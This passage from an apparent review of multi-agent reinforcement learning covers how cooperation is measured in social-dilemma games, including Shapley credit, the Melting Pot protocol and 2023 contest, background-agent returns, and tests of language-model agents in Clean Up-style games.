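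Removing one agent at a time and measuring how far the total reward falls is simpler, but it fails when agents can replace each other. If two agents clean when one is enough to keep the apples growing, removing either one doesn't lower the total, so neither gets credit for cleaning.

| Group | Agent | Return | Fall in total if it leaves | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cleaner, three harvesters | Cleaner | 0 | 36 | 18 |
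| | Each harvester | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Two cleaners, three harvesters | Each cleaner | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| | Each harvester | 12 | 12 | 8 |

With two cleaners, removing just one doesn't change the group's earnings, so each looks useless, but removing both would reduce the earnings to zero. The Shapley value of each cleaner is 6 because the calculation also includes coalitions in which the other cleaner is missing.

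The number of simulations needed to calculate the value grows quickly with the number of agents, because *n* agents can form $2^n$ coalitions, counting the empty one. Four agents can form 16, the seven players of Clean Up can form 128, and the 16 players of Allelopathic Harvest can form 65,536. If each coalition needed 20 episodes to average out luck, Allelopathic Harvest would take about 1.3 million episodes. Tešić and colleagues mention approximations that need fewer simulations. A common approach is to average over a random sample of joining orders.

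More computing power wouldn't solve some other problems. Agents trained in a group of seven may behave strangely in a group of two, and the result depends on whether the researcher removes the other five agents or replaces them with idle ones. Even an exact Shapley value measures an agent's contribution, not its willingness to contribute. The cleaner in the example gets 18 whether it gives weight to the others' rewards or has never learned to find the orchard.

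### Other reasons for a high total

Groups can also differ in their totals without differing in how much they cooperate. If the three harvesters were slower and collected 8 apples each, the total would fall from 36 to 24, even though the same agent did the same cleaning. In Perolat and colleagues' game, greater skill at harvesting lowered the total for a while, because better harvesters emptied the orchard.

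An easy environment can also raise the total. If apples grew without any cleaning, the four agents would earn 48 between them, more than the group with a cleaner. A game's self-interest level therefore helps in interpreting the total, because it measures how strong the incentive to defect is.

A third reason is that one agent may be responsible for most of the group's success. In Hughes and colleagues' version of the apple game, giving one agent out of five a dislike of earning less than the others was enough to raise the group's total, because that agent punished those who harvested too much. The other four were ordinary self-interested learners, but a group average would not distinguish them from the fifth. Training all agents on the group's total return can make this worse, because an agent then gets the same reward as the others whether or not it works, which researchers call the lazy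 agent problem.

When the tested agents play with unfamiliar partners, the group's total return includes the partners' returns, so a strong partner can make a weak agent look good.

### Comparing results across rewards and scales

When researchers change the agents' rewards to encourage cooperation, it becomes hard to tell whether an algorithm is good at finding cooperation or whether its reward has already removed the dilemma. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, address this by separating payoffs, which the rules of a game determine, from the rewards that agents learn from. Each of their 20 environments offers three kinds of reward. If $\pi_i$ is agent *i*'s payoff, they are

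$$U_i^{\text{private}} = \pi_i, \qquad U_i^{\text{integrated}} = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j, \qquad U_i^{\text{cooperative}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \pi_j,$$

where $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that agent *i*'s reward gives to agent *j*'s payoff.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, changing the reward can remove the dilemma. Under the private reward, defecting is always better by 1. Under the integrated reward with weight *D*, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 3*D* by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4*D* by cooperating and 1 + *D* by defecting. If *D* is above 1/3, cooperating is better in both cases, so a purely reward-seeking learner would have no reason to defect. The cooperative reward also removes the dilemma.

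Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in every environment with each kind of reward and seven random seeds, for 6,720 combinations in all. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so comparing several seeds shows how much the results depend on luck. If an algorithm does well only with the cooperative reward, its success depends on the researcher's choice of reward. The environments have two to six agents in the main study, last 40 to 200 steps, and cover mutual dependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity. Four represent real relationships, such as Samsung and Sony's joint production of LCD panels, in which Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff and Samsung puts a weight of 0.64 on Sony's.

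The collection also includes reference policies that help identify easy environments, where a high total means little because selfish players would have earned nearly as much. Some of these policies compute what selfish players would do in equilibrium or what would be best for the group, and 101 others always contribute a fixed amount. In all 20 environments, an agent only chooses how much to contribute. Skill at moving around a map therefore doesn't affect the results, but the environments also can't test whether an agent can find the river and clean it.

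When the training reward differs from the payoff, researchers should calculate group measures from the payoff. In the example, two cooperators each get a payoff of 3, but with *D* = 0.5 their integrated rewards would be 4.5 each, although the game has not changed. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace for a twelve-agent harvesting game whose rewards change during training, and calculates all four from the original rewards.

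Other recent work reports only one number per game. Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, try to stop agents from endlessly adapting to each other in circles by removing the part of their combined learning updates that causes this. They tested the method in ten Melting Pot scenarios with five seeds each and reported returns as percentages on a normalised scale. One version averaged 98.7%, compared with 78.1% for MAPPO, the algorithm they built on.

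In each of the ten scenarios, the best method scored exactly 100% and an older algorithm, COMA, scored exactly 0%, which suggests that the scale runs from the worst to the best of the methods compared. A score of 100% can therefore be a poor result. If three methods collected 2, 5 and 10 apples where 200 were possible, they would score 0%, 37.5% and 100%. The Melting Pot contest instead used a fixed range based on earlier baseline results. An entry could score above 1 or below 0, and adding a new entry didn't change the other scores.

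In Clean Up, the same version scored 100%, with a standard error of 25.9 points, and MAPPO scored 86.2%. The 13.8-point difference is smaller than that error, so it is not convincing. Even a reliable difference would not show whether the agents took turns cleaning or left it all to one of them. The scores are evidence about how stably and successfully the agents learned, which is what Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve, rather than about prosocial behaviour.

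### Whether cooperation lasts

A score from the end of training shows only how the agents behave at that point. Perolat and colleagues would have reported a healthy orchard if they had stopped training after 800 episodes, but a ruined one around episode 1,500. A group that has learned to cooperate may also stop cooperating if training continues.

In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this by continuing to train agents that already cooperated. They used two small two-agent games. In MinEx, the agents specialise in different goods and exchange them. CleanUp-lite is a reduced version of Clean Up on a 5-by-4 grid. The researchers regularly paused learning to check whether the agents still met a fixed standard. In CleanUp-lite, for example, the agents together had to earn at least 5 and keep pollution below a set limit. The researchers counted cooperation as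 lost only after five failed checks in a row.

Hao and colleagues suspected a common feature of policy gradient methods. Many of these methods train a critic, which predicts future reward, alongside the policy, and the two share layers of a neural network. Corrections to the critic therefore also change the layers that determine the agent's actions. To test this, they compared a critic that could change the shared layers, a critic that could not, and a version with no critic.

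They also multiplied all training rewards by a constant between 0.25 and 4. This leaves the game's incentives unchanged, just as payoffs of 16, 12, 4 and 0 make the same Prisoner's Dilemma as 4, 3, 1 and 0, but larger constants make the critic's errors larger. In single updates, the critic's pull on the shared layers rose from 0.22 at the lowest scale to 8.51 at the highest, while the policy's pull stayed near 0.15. The table gives the share of runs that lost cooperation, with 60 runs per cell for MinEx and 20 for CleanUp-lite.

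| Game and critic | Scale 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinEx, critic changes shared layers | 3% | 2% | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| MinEx, critic cannot change them | 5% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| MinEx, no critic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CleanUp-lite, critic changes shared layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| CleanUp-lite, critic cannot change them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CleanUp-lite, no critic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

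At the unmodified scale of 1, half of the MinEx runs with the standard arrangement lost cooperation, although the incentives to cooperate had not changed. At scale 4, every such run lost cooperation at some point, but 5% were cooperating at the final check, so checking only at the end would have missed the losses in those runs.

Cooperation can break down even without a critic. In the table, MinEx used Adam, which adapts the size of each learning step, and CleanUp-lite used plain gradient descent. When the researchers swapped the two optimisers, none of the 225 MinEx runs lost cooperation, but all 300 CleanUp-lite runs did, including those without a critic. How long cooperation lasts therefore depends on the combination of game and learning method. Both games are very small, and runs that kept cooperating might have failed later. The standard for CleanUp-lite is also based on group results,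 so a pair could pass even if one agent did all the cleaning.

These findings matter most for agents that keep learning after deployment. But even agents that no longer learn, like those in the Melting Pot contest, may stop cooperating if the environment changes. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, measure how well a group maintains its collective well-being through a disruption. They track how much each agent has eaten, how many apples remain, how unequal consumption is and how long agents wait between apples. They compare each indicator in disrupted and undisrupted episodes, both during the decline and during the recovery.

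A harmonic mean combines the four indicators, giving low scores more influence than an ordinary average would. If three indicators scored 1 and the fourth 0.25, the ordinary average would be 0.81 and the harmonic mean 0.57. A group therefore can't easily make up for severe inequality by eating more.

The team ranked 500 episodes of random play by this measure and used the ranking to infer a reward that favours resilient behaviour. They then trained two agents on both this reward and the usual reward for eating apples. In the test, the team removed apples, later slowed regrowth, and finally made one agent move at random for 150 steps. The agents ate the last apple, which made regrowth impossible, in 13.2% of 500 episodes, much less often than agents trained with standard methods. They also ate more apples in total. They were significantly more resilient than agents trained only to eat apples,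 but not significantly more resilient than agents trained with QMIX, a method for training teams.

A larger test with four agents and a single disruption gave similar results. Agents trained with the new reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained only to eat apples. The two groups' resilience scores, 0.889 and 0.814 respectively, did not differ significantly. The last-apple count is the stronger evidence because the researchers used the resilience score to build the training reward, so they should expect that score to favour their own agents.

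Agents that do very little can also get a high resilience score. Some of the rewards that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried produced resilient groups that preserved the apples but hardly ate any. The researchers therefore chose among the rewards based on resilience, consumption, last apples eaten and consistency across episodes.

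## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Most of the agents described so far played only with partners they had trained with. Agents that learn together adapt to each other, and the habits they develop can fail with other partners. Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot to detect such failures. They compare the problem to one facing a maker of self-driving cars. The company can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival models or, if they sell well, the majority on the road, so the cars have to drive well in both cases.

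### Why success in training can mislead

A group can succeed in training through a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents learn Clean Up together, and two of them always clean while the other five always harvest. A test then fills two player slots by drawing from this group at random with replacement, and fills the other five slots with unfamiliar agents that never clean. The chance that neither of the two drawn agents is a cleaner is (5/7)², or about 51%. So in about half of the episodes nobody cleans the river, even though each agent from the group behaves as it did in training.

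In the game Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of reactions running. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained on it with an algorithm called OPRE did well in training but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some of the agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

Agents may also never have met a defector in training. In Melting Pot's versions of Stag Hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different options, agents trained on a shared reward did about as well in training as self-interested ones. With unfamiliar partners, the shared-reward agents' scores fell closer to those of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them. Groups can also settle on different conventions, such as which berries to plant, so a newcomer that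 keeps following its old group's convention gets in the way.

### The Melting Pot protocol

A researcher first trains a focal population on a substrate. Almost any training method is allowed, including changing the rewards or giving the agents extra information about other players, as long as the agents never meet the background agents used in the test. The agents already know the map and the rules when the test begins, so the new challenge comes from the other players. The test is called "zero-shot" because the agents get no further training.

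Next, the evaluator mixes the two populations. The scenario fixes which player slots are focal and which are background, and the evaluator fills each slot with a random draw from the matching population. This random draw prevents a researcher from assigning one agent to clean and another to harvest, so the agents have to work out their roles during play.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. In Clean Up, for example, they might have to keep the river clean despite a few background agents that only eat. In visitor mode, focal agents are the minority and might join a group that already takes turns cleaning. A population needs to do well in both modes. An agent that never cleans can do well as a visitor among six cleaners, but a population of such agents fails as residents. The 2021 edition also had a universalization mode, in which copies of one agent filled every slot,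 to test what happens when everyone behaves the same way.

The score is the focal players' average return, or focal per-capita return. This is the contest's formula from earlier with the random draws written out:

$$\bar{R}(f \mid c, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)\right], \qquad \pi_i \sim \begin{cases} f & \text{if } c_i = 1,\\ g & \text{if } c_i = 0.\end{cases}$$

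Here *f* is the focal population, *g* is the background population, and $c_i$ is 1 if slot *i* is focal and 0 otherwise. The number of focal slots is *m*, and $\pi_i$ is the policy drawn for slot *i*. Suppose two focal agents in Clean Up eat 30 and 50 apples, and five background agents eat 10 each. The focal per-capita return is 40, and it would still be 40 if the background agents had eaten nothing. Background agents affect the score only by changing the focal agents' returns.

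Agapiou and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted one that would work for all 50-plus substrates in the enlarged collection. The players' total return would not work, since it is always zero in purely competitive games.

Returns also differ greatly in size from game to game, so the last step is to put them on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}.$$

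In the published baseline results, $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest returns of any agent tested in the scenario. The lowest usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest usually comes from an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps to maximise its own reward.

This scale can make agents look better than they are if its top or bottom is too low. Exploiters are selfish learners, and in one Clean Up scenario they did no better than random play, which put the top of the scale far below what a cooperative population could reach. In Coins, the random agent gets a large negative return, which lowers the bottom. For example, if the random agent earned −100, an agent that never cooperates earned 0 and the best agent earned 10, the uncooperative agent would score 0.91. Agapiou and colleagues warn that all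 their agents' scores in Coins look strong, although none of the agents learned to cooperate.

The score also partly reflects how well an agent learned the game. The V-MPO algorithm came first in the 2021 results and the standard actor-critic baseline came last, but the baseline came first in the next edition. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because the baseline had gained a network layer that adjusts for the size of rewards, which V-MPO had used all along.

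### How the background agents are made

The background agents, or bots, are mostly trained too, but their designers have an easier job than the contestants. A designer decides how a bot should behave and can then reward it for particular events that the game's software records, such as one player zapping another or someone eating an apple. Focal agents have to learn instead from pixels and the game's own rewards.

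Some behaviour is too complicated for a single reward. In these cases the designers train a "puppet", a network that can follow several goals. During training, the goal switches at random intervals and the puppet gets a reward for following the current one. The network contains several basic policies $\pi_z$ and mixes them as

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z\,\pi_z(a \mid x),$$

where *a* is an action, *x* is what the puppet observes, and the weights $\alpha_z$ depend on the goal. A short hand-written script then chooses the goal during play. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning.

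Bots have to behave as intended with agents they have never met. The designers therefore usually train them alongside some "free" agents, which learn from the game's normal rewards and are likely to resemble the agents under test. They then run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some familiar and some not, and reject it if it doesn't do what they trained it to do. This check can't cover everything contestants might submit, and a bot may still behave oddly when it meets a strategy unlike any it encountered in training.

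For the 2023 contest, the organisers published 22 scenarios for teams to practise on. The table gives examples from *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*.

| Substrate | Public scenarios | Example with focal agents as residents | Example with focal agents as visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | Visitors plant red or green berries | The residents plant green berries |
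| Clean Up | 9 | Visitors never clean | The residents clean for everyone |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 6 | Visitors always defect | The residents always cooperate |
| Territory: Rooms | 4 | One visitor is aggressive | The residents do nothing |

Other scenarios include bots that take turns and bots that retaliate after one or more defections. A focal population that always cooperates would do well with some of these partners and badly with others.

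### The 2023 contest

The contest attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Each team submitted a population for each of the four games, and the organisers evaluated the entries in three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
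| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the first phase, teams could examine the background agents' code and submit twice a day. In the ten-day practice phase, they could still change their agents and saw their scores on a random sample of three held-out scenarios per game, but they could not see the background agents in those scenarios. For the final phase, each team could enter only existing submissions, up to three, and was ranked by the best one.

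Trivedi and colleagues describe the final phase as a test of zero-shot generalisation. This is true of the agents but only partly true of their developers, who could already have used scores from 12 of the 51 scenarios (about 24%) to adjust their entries. The rest were variations on the public scenarios, with changes such as different numbers of focal agents or new mixtures of bots. The organisers later suspected that the public and final scenarios were more similar than intended.

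The ranking seems to order teams reliably by focal return. The 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams overlapped very little. The order also stayed the same when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarters of the episodes, although the gaps between teams shrank. The eight entries above the baseline used varied methods, including reinforcement learning with modified rewards, training for teamwork, and imitation combined with reinforcement learning.

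The winning entry's agents followed hand-written rules and learned nothing from reward. The developers wrote a set of rules for each game, watched how the agents performed in different scenarios, and adjusted the rules. Trivedi and colleagues credit the entry's success to this repeated refinement and to the games being fairly easy for people to understand. They suggest that trained agents might have had the advantage in more complicated games.

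### How the winner treated outsiders

*Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules submitted by a team called Marlshmallows, which match this account of the winner. The contest did not allow agents to communicate, but they could watch each other, and the team used this to tell its own agents from the bots.

In Territory: Rooms, each of the team's agents opened with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the beam that paints walls. If a neighbour didn't perform the same sequence, the agent treated it as an outsider. An agent could usually see only four of the eight other players at the start, so the team added a second signal for later meetings. When two players first saw each other, each had to fire the painting beam. A bot might do this by chance, so the agents also treated anyone they had seen fire it more than eight times as an outsider, since the team's own agents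 used the beam only as a greeting and each had only eight others to greet.

The agents then claimed the nearest walls that were free or belonged to outsiders. At step 70 they started breaking through walls to reach more of them. When an outsider was within reach, they manoeuvred to shoot it while staying out of its line of fire. They used the delay before it could fire again, and they retreated when hit or while their own beam recharged. Trivedi and colleagues describe a recorded episode in which two focal agents first eliminate the only background agent and then share the territory peacefully.

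The scoring rule rewards this strategy. Eliminating a player frees its walls, and the victim's loss doesn't count because the victim isn't focal. The agents cooperated only with copies of themselves that knew the same signal, which is much easier than learning to cooperate with a stranger.

The rules for Clean Up also began with recognition, but the result was less harmful. The agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others in line harvested. A cleaner left for the orchard if, in the previous 20 steps, it had seen no pollution or had seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). One contest scenario contains bots that start cleaning when a focal agent does. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes an example from this scenario in which focal agents get the bots to start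 cleaning and then only eat. The organisers note that this outcome need not be antisocial, since the river does get cleaned, but the bots do the work.

The rules worked poorly for the team in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents preferred red items, which stand for defection, and interacted with the nearest player once they had collected two. Every player starts with one item of each colour, so such an agent holds three red items and one green, and cooperates with probability 0.25. When two of these agents meet, each receives 1.69 on average, while two agents that had collected green items instead would receive 2.69 each. As residents, the team's agents mostly met each other, but they had no way to recognise each other in this game. Trivedi and colleagues report that, of the eight entries they examined closely, the winning entry did worst in this game.

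Other teams also wanted to treat their own agents better than the bots. The team rookie, which trained its agents but added prior strategies, had them paint the middle of each wall first in Territory so they could recognize each other. In Allelopathic Harvest, it planned to have them turn blue, an unpopular color, but it mixed up the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day. MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, believed the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against the rest. Its agents couldn't tell from images which players were focal, so it trained them to cooperate with everyone.

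MeltingTeam's agents may therefore look more prosocial than the winner's only because they had no way to tell each other from outsiders. Their cooperation with outsiders is good evidence of how they behave, but they might act differently if they could recognise each other.

### What the ranking missed

The organisers compared the focal agents' returns with those of the unfamiliar background agents they played with. Teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the background agents with low returns, and this problem was particularly severe for agents that followed hand-written rules.

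Results were also uneven across the games. The top two teams did extremely well in a few and very badly in others, and an average score doesn't show this. Suppose one of eight entries gets normalised scores of 2.0, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.3 in the four games, and another gets 1.0 in each. The uneven entry wins on average score, by 1.15 to 1.0. But if it comes first in two games and last in two, its average rank is only 4.5, while the other entry would have an average rank of 2 if it came second in every game.

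Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, but had not considered what people could do with hand-written rules. They concluded that ranking teams by substrate would have stopped specialists from winning, and that more varied scenarios would help. They also recommended using several measures of social welfare instead of one, to discourage antisocial strategies.

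The first lesson applies to learning agents as well as hand-written rules. Learning agents could discover a recognition signal if training rewarded them for telling their own population from others. Under the usual protocol, they have little incentive to do so because they train without the background agents.

### Scoring the effect on background agents

Trivedi and colleagues propose the background agents' per-capita return as an additional measure. It would show whether focal agents achieve their results at others' expense, and might indicate how trained agents would affect people. Leibo and colleagues had already measured background returns in 2021, before the contest, along with how equally the background agents shared them.

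In those results, background agents earned more on average when the focal agents had trained on a shared reward, except in Chemistry and a cooking game, where the focal agents had never learned to do their part. In Chicken, the background agents' average return rose greatly, but their returns became slightly less equal, probably because not all of them found a cooperative partner to team up with or exploit. A high background return can mean that the focal agents are generous or that they let others take advantage of them.

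The payoffs of the contest's Prisoner's Dilemma show why the measure needs care. The table assumes that both players use pure strategies.

| Background agent | Focal agent | Focal return | Background return | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

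Adding background returns to the score corrects the ranking when the partner is cooperative, because the focal agent gets more by defecting but the average of both returns is higher if it cooperates. But if the partner always defects, the average is higher when the focal agent lets itself be exploited. A simple sum or average would therefore undermine the contest's aim of finding agents that are hard to exploit. It would also penalise an agent for zapping a free rider in Clean Up, even if this got the free rider to start cleaning later.

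A better approach is to keep the two returns separate and interpret the background return according to how the background agents behave. If they cooperate or leave others alone, a low return is a warning sign. In Territory, for instance, focal agents have no need to remove a bot that does nothing. If the background agents are aggressors or free riders, a low return may only mean that the focal agents defended themselves. Researchers could also compare the background return with what the same bots earn alongside a reference population. A focal agent that defects against a constant defector would then look no worse than a sensible reference agent that does the same.

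Which scenarios researchers include also matters. Leibo and colleagues left resident-mode scenarios out of their background measurements because they had too few background agents for a large enough sample. But the recorded attack in Territory took place in this mode, with two focal agents against a single bot. Running more episodes would provide the missing data.

Even with these precautions, background returns measure the focal agents' effect on others, not their intentions or abilities. For example, an agent that stands still in Clean Up leaves more apples for everyone else. A high background return is therefore stronger evidence of prosocial ability when the focal agents also earn high returns.

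### Newer tests with language models

Melting Pot's agents know the rules of the game before they meet strangers. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) adds hidden rules to Clean Up and an apple-harvesting game and changes them from one episode to the next, so agents have to work out the rules and their unfamiliar partners at the same time. It tested large language models, which chose their actions from text descriptions of what they could see, rather than agents trained by reinforcement learning on the games.

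OpenCleanup has four basic tools. Picking up two in a particular order may produce a cleaning tool, but only seven of the 16 ordered pairs have an effect. There are 57,657,600 ways to assign the seven effects to the pairs. In OpenHarvest, the reward for an apple and the speed at which it grows back depend on its colour and ripeness, which gives 60,466,176 possible sets of rules. Each episode keeps the same map and rules for five trials of up to 400 steps. The agents can't talk to each other, but each keeps notes from one trial to the next, so it can learn about its partners as well as the rules.

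The researchers first tested teams of five copies of the same model, using eight models and three random seeds per game. To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, they calculated the effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. This number is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 2 if two agents split all the cleaning evenly. For seven of the eight models, the effective number of cleaners fell over the trials.

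A falling number can mean that agents are specialising sensibly or that some are free-riding, so Guo and colleagues also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high rate and maintained their returns, which suggests specialisation. Teams of four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less and earned less in later trials. One GPT-6-Sol agent noted that it had eaten 44 apples without clearing any waste.

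In OpenHarvest, every team ate its last apple before the end of every trial, and no more could grow back after that. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive longest and had the highest average return per agent, at 13.5, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six models. Claude's agents ate 72% of their apples at the most rewarding stage, while GPT-6-Sol's ate only 52% of theirs. Better knowledge of the payoffs doesn't explain Claude's lead over GPT-6-Sol, because by the last trial Claude's agents knew 76% of the hidden payoffs and GPT-6-Sol's knew 78%.

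The researchers then put five different models together in each game. In OpenCleanup, the Claude agent kept cleaning although two of its partners had almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. However, the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the partners that cleaned least gained most. In OpenHarvest, the same model stopped limiting its harvest. After seeing the others strip the trees, one Claude agent wrote: "Apples held back mostly go to others." The mixed team emptied the orchard about as fast as the weaker models' own teams had.

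One explanation is that the two games give different incentives when nobody else cooperates. Guo and colleagues measured these with agents told to care either about the group or only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than a player in a group without any cooperators, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. In OpenHarvest, an agent always earned more by defecting. Continuing to clean may therefore have been the Claude agent's best selfish choice, so the experiment can't establish that the agent was generous.

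The mixed game shows that a model's success with copies of itself doesn't guarantee success with other partners. But the game uses only three seeds and one line-up of models, with no fixed background population. Replacing one of a model's four partners would probably change its result, so results from this line-up are hard to compare with those from a later one.

### Learning about a teammate during play

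Agents that keep interacting with the same stranger could in principle learn how it behaves. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a two-player cooking game, using in-context reinforcement learning, in which a trained network adapts by reading its record of recent observations, actions and rewards, without changing its weights. One method, Algorithm Distillation, learns from records of other agents improving with practice. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict the best action from examples of expert play.

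The players share all rewards in this game, so it is not a social dilemma. It tests only whether an agent can work out how a partner behaves and adjust, which helps with cooperation in mixed-motive games but is not enough for it.

The training data came from play with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning. After filtering, it contained about 150 million steps. The test teammates followed four kinds of hand-written rules and ranged from those that contributed almost nothing to those that could do the whole job alone. Each agent played 100 episodes with the same teammate, first in familiar kitchens and then in new ones. The table gives average returns, including those of AMAGO-Offline, which trains directly to maximise reward.

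| Method | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random play | 7.4 | 8.0 |

In familiar kitchens, the differences were much smaller than the variation between teammates and kitchens. In new kitchens, random play had the highest average. Returns stayed flat over the 100 episodes, so the agents hardly adapted to their teammates. Longer records, larger networks and information about the teammate's actions didn't solve the problem.

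The teammate's skill often mattered more than the agent's. In four of the six familiar kitchens, a random player earned between 35 and 40 with the most capable teammates, and the two in-context methods earned 40. With the least capable teammates, all three earned zero or less in these kitchens. In one wide kitchen, a random player with such a teammate earned 0, while Algorithm Distillation earned −18.0 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −23.4, which suggests that they were getting in their teammate's way. Jing and colleagues deliberately made the test teammates very different from the training teammates and tested only one cooking game, so their results don't rule out adaptation to more familiar kinds of partner.

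### Is Melting Pot solved?

Agapiou and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Melting Pot was far from solved. Trivedi and colleagues still called it unsolved in 2024, with plenty of room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios. Neither of the two 2026 benchmarks shows whether this is still true. OpenSocialJax has different rules, uses language models and lacks a held-out background population, and the cooking benchmark has no conflict of interest. The results of Zhang and colleagues in ten Melting Pot scenarios don't show it either, because their percentages appear to compare the methods only with each other.

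To settle the question, researchers would need to run current agents in the contest's 51 scenarios and compare their results with a credible estimate of the best possible result. Exploiters don't always provide that estimate, especially in games like Clean Up that require cooperation. A high focal return would not be enough either, because the contest's winner achieved one partly by eliminating the unfamiliar agents it was supposed to cooperate with.

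## Convention following

When an agent joins an unfamiliar group, the others may already share a convention. For example, two practice scenarios in the Melting Pot contest place the tested agents in Allelopathic Harvest with bots that plant green berries in one scenario and red berries in the other. Agapiou and colleagues say that scenarios where the tested agents are in the minority often test whether an agent can observe the majority's conventions and norms and act accordingly without retraining.

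### What makes a pattern a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential definition in his 1969 book *Convention*. He starts from coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together for mutual benefit in more than one way. Drivers, for example, can all keep left or all keep right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, Lewis counts a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention if it meets five conditions:

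1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about how the group's actions could combine.
4. As long as all but one at most conform, everyone prefers that all do.
5. There is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer all to follow if all but one at most followed it.

The group must also have common knowledge of these facts, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The fourth condition makes a convention self-sustaining. The fifth makes it arbitrary, which rules out behaviors such as breathing that have no workable alternative.

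Some of these conditions are too strict for learning agents in mixed-motive games. Several philosophers reject the common-knowledge requirement even for people, and Tyler Burge points out that an isolated society could have a conventional language while believing that no other language is possible. The third condition excludes groups whose members want different colours of berry. A looser version is enough for testing agents. It requires that a group has at least two workable patterns and that each member does better by following whichever one the others follow.

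The looser version also covers conventions about property, which the economist Robert Sugden argues Lewis's definition leaves out. In the game of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, one such convention is that whoever already holds an item defects and the other player gives way. The holder gets 4 and the other player gets 1, and neither can gain by deviating alone. But the player who gives way would get 3 if the holder gave way too, so it prefers that the holder not conform, which violates Lewis's fourth condition. In Territory: Rooms, leaving each room to the player who started in it could be a convention of this kind.

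Other behaviour can look the same as following a convention until something changes.

| Behaviour | Why the agent does it | If the others switch to a different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Following a convention | It gains by fitting in with what the others do | It switches too |
| Obeying a norm | Others approve of it or punish departures | It switches if approval and punishment do |
| Habit | It has done so before | It carries on as before |
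| Imitation | It copies what it sees | It copies the new pattern, even at a loss |
| Plain coordination | It fits its action to a partner's on the spot | It works out each case afresh |

Conventions often turn into norms. Lewis argued that once people expect and want each other to conform, they tend to reproach or distrust anyone who doesn't. Critics such as Margaret Gilbert think he made the link too loose, because on his definition a group could have a convention that nobody enforces. This looseness is useful for measurement because a researcher can turn zapping off and check whether an agent still plants green. An agent that plants green only to avoid being zapped may go back to planting red when no one is nearby.

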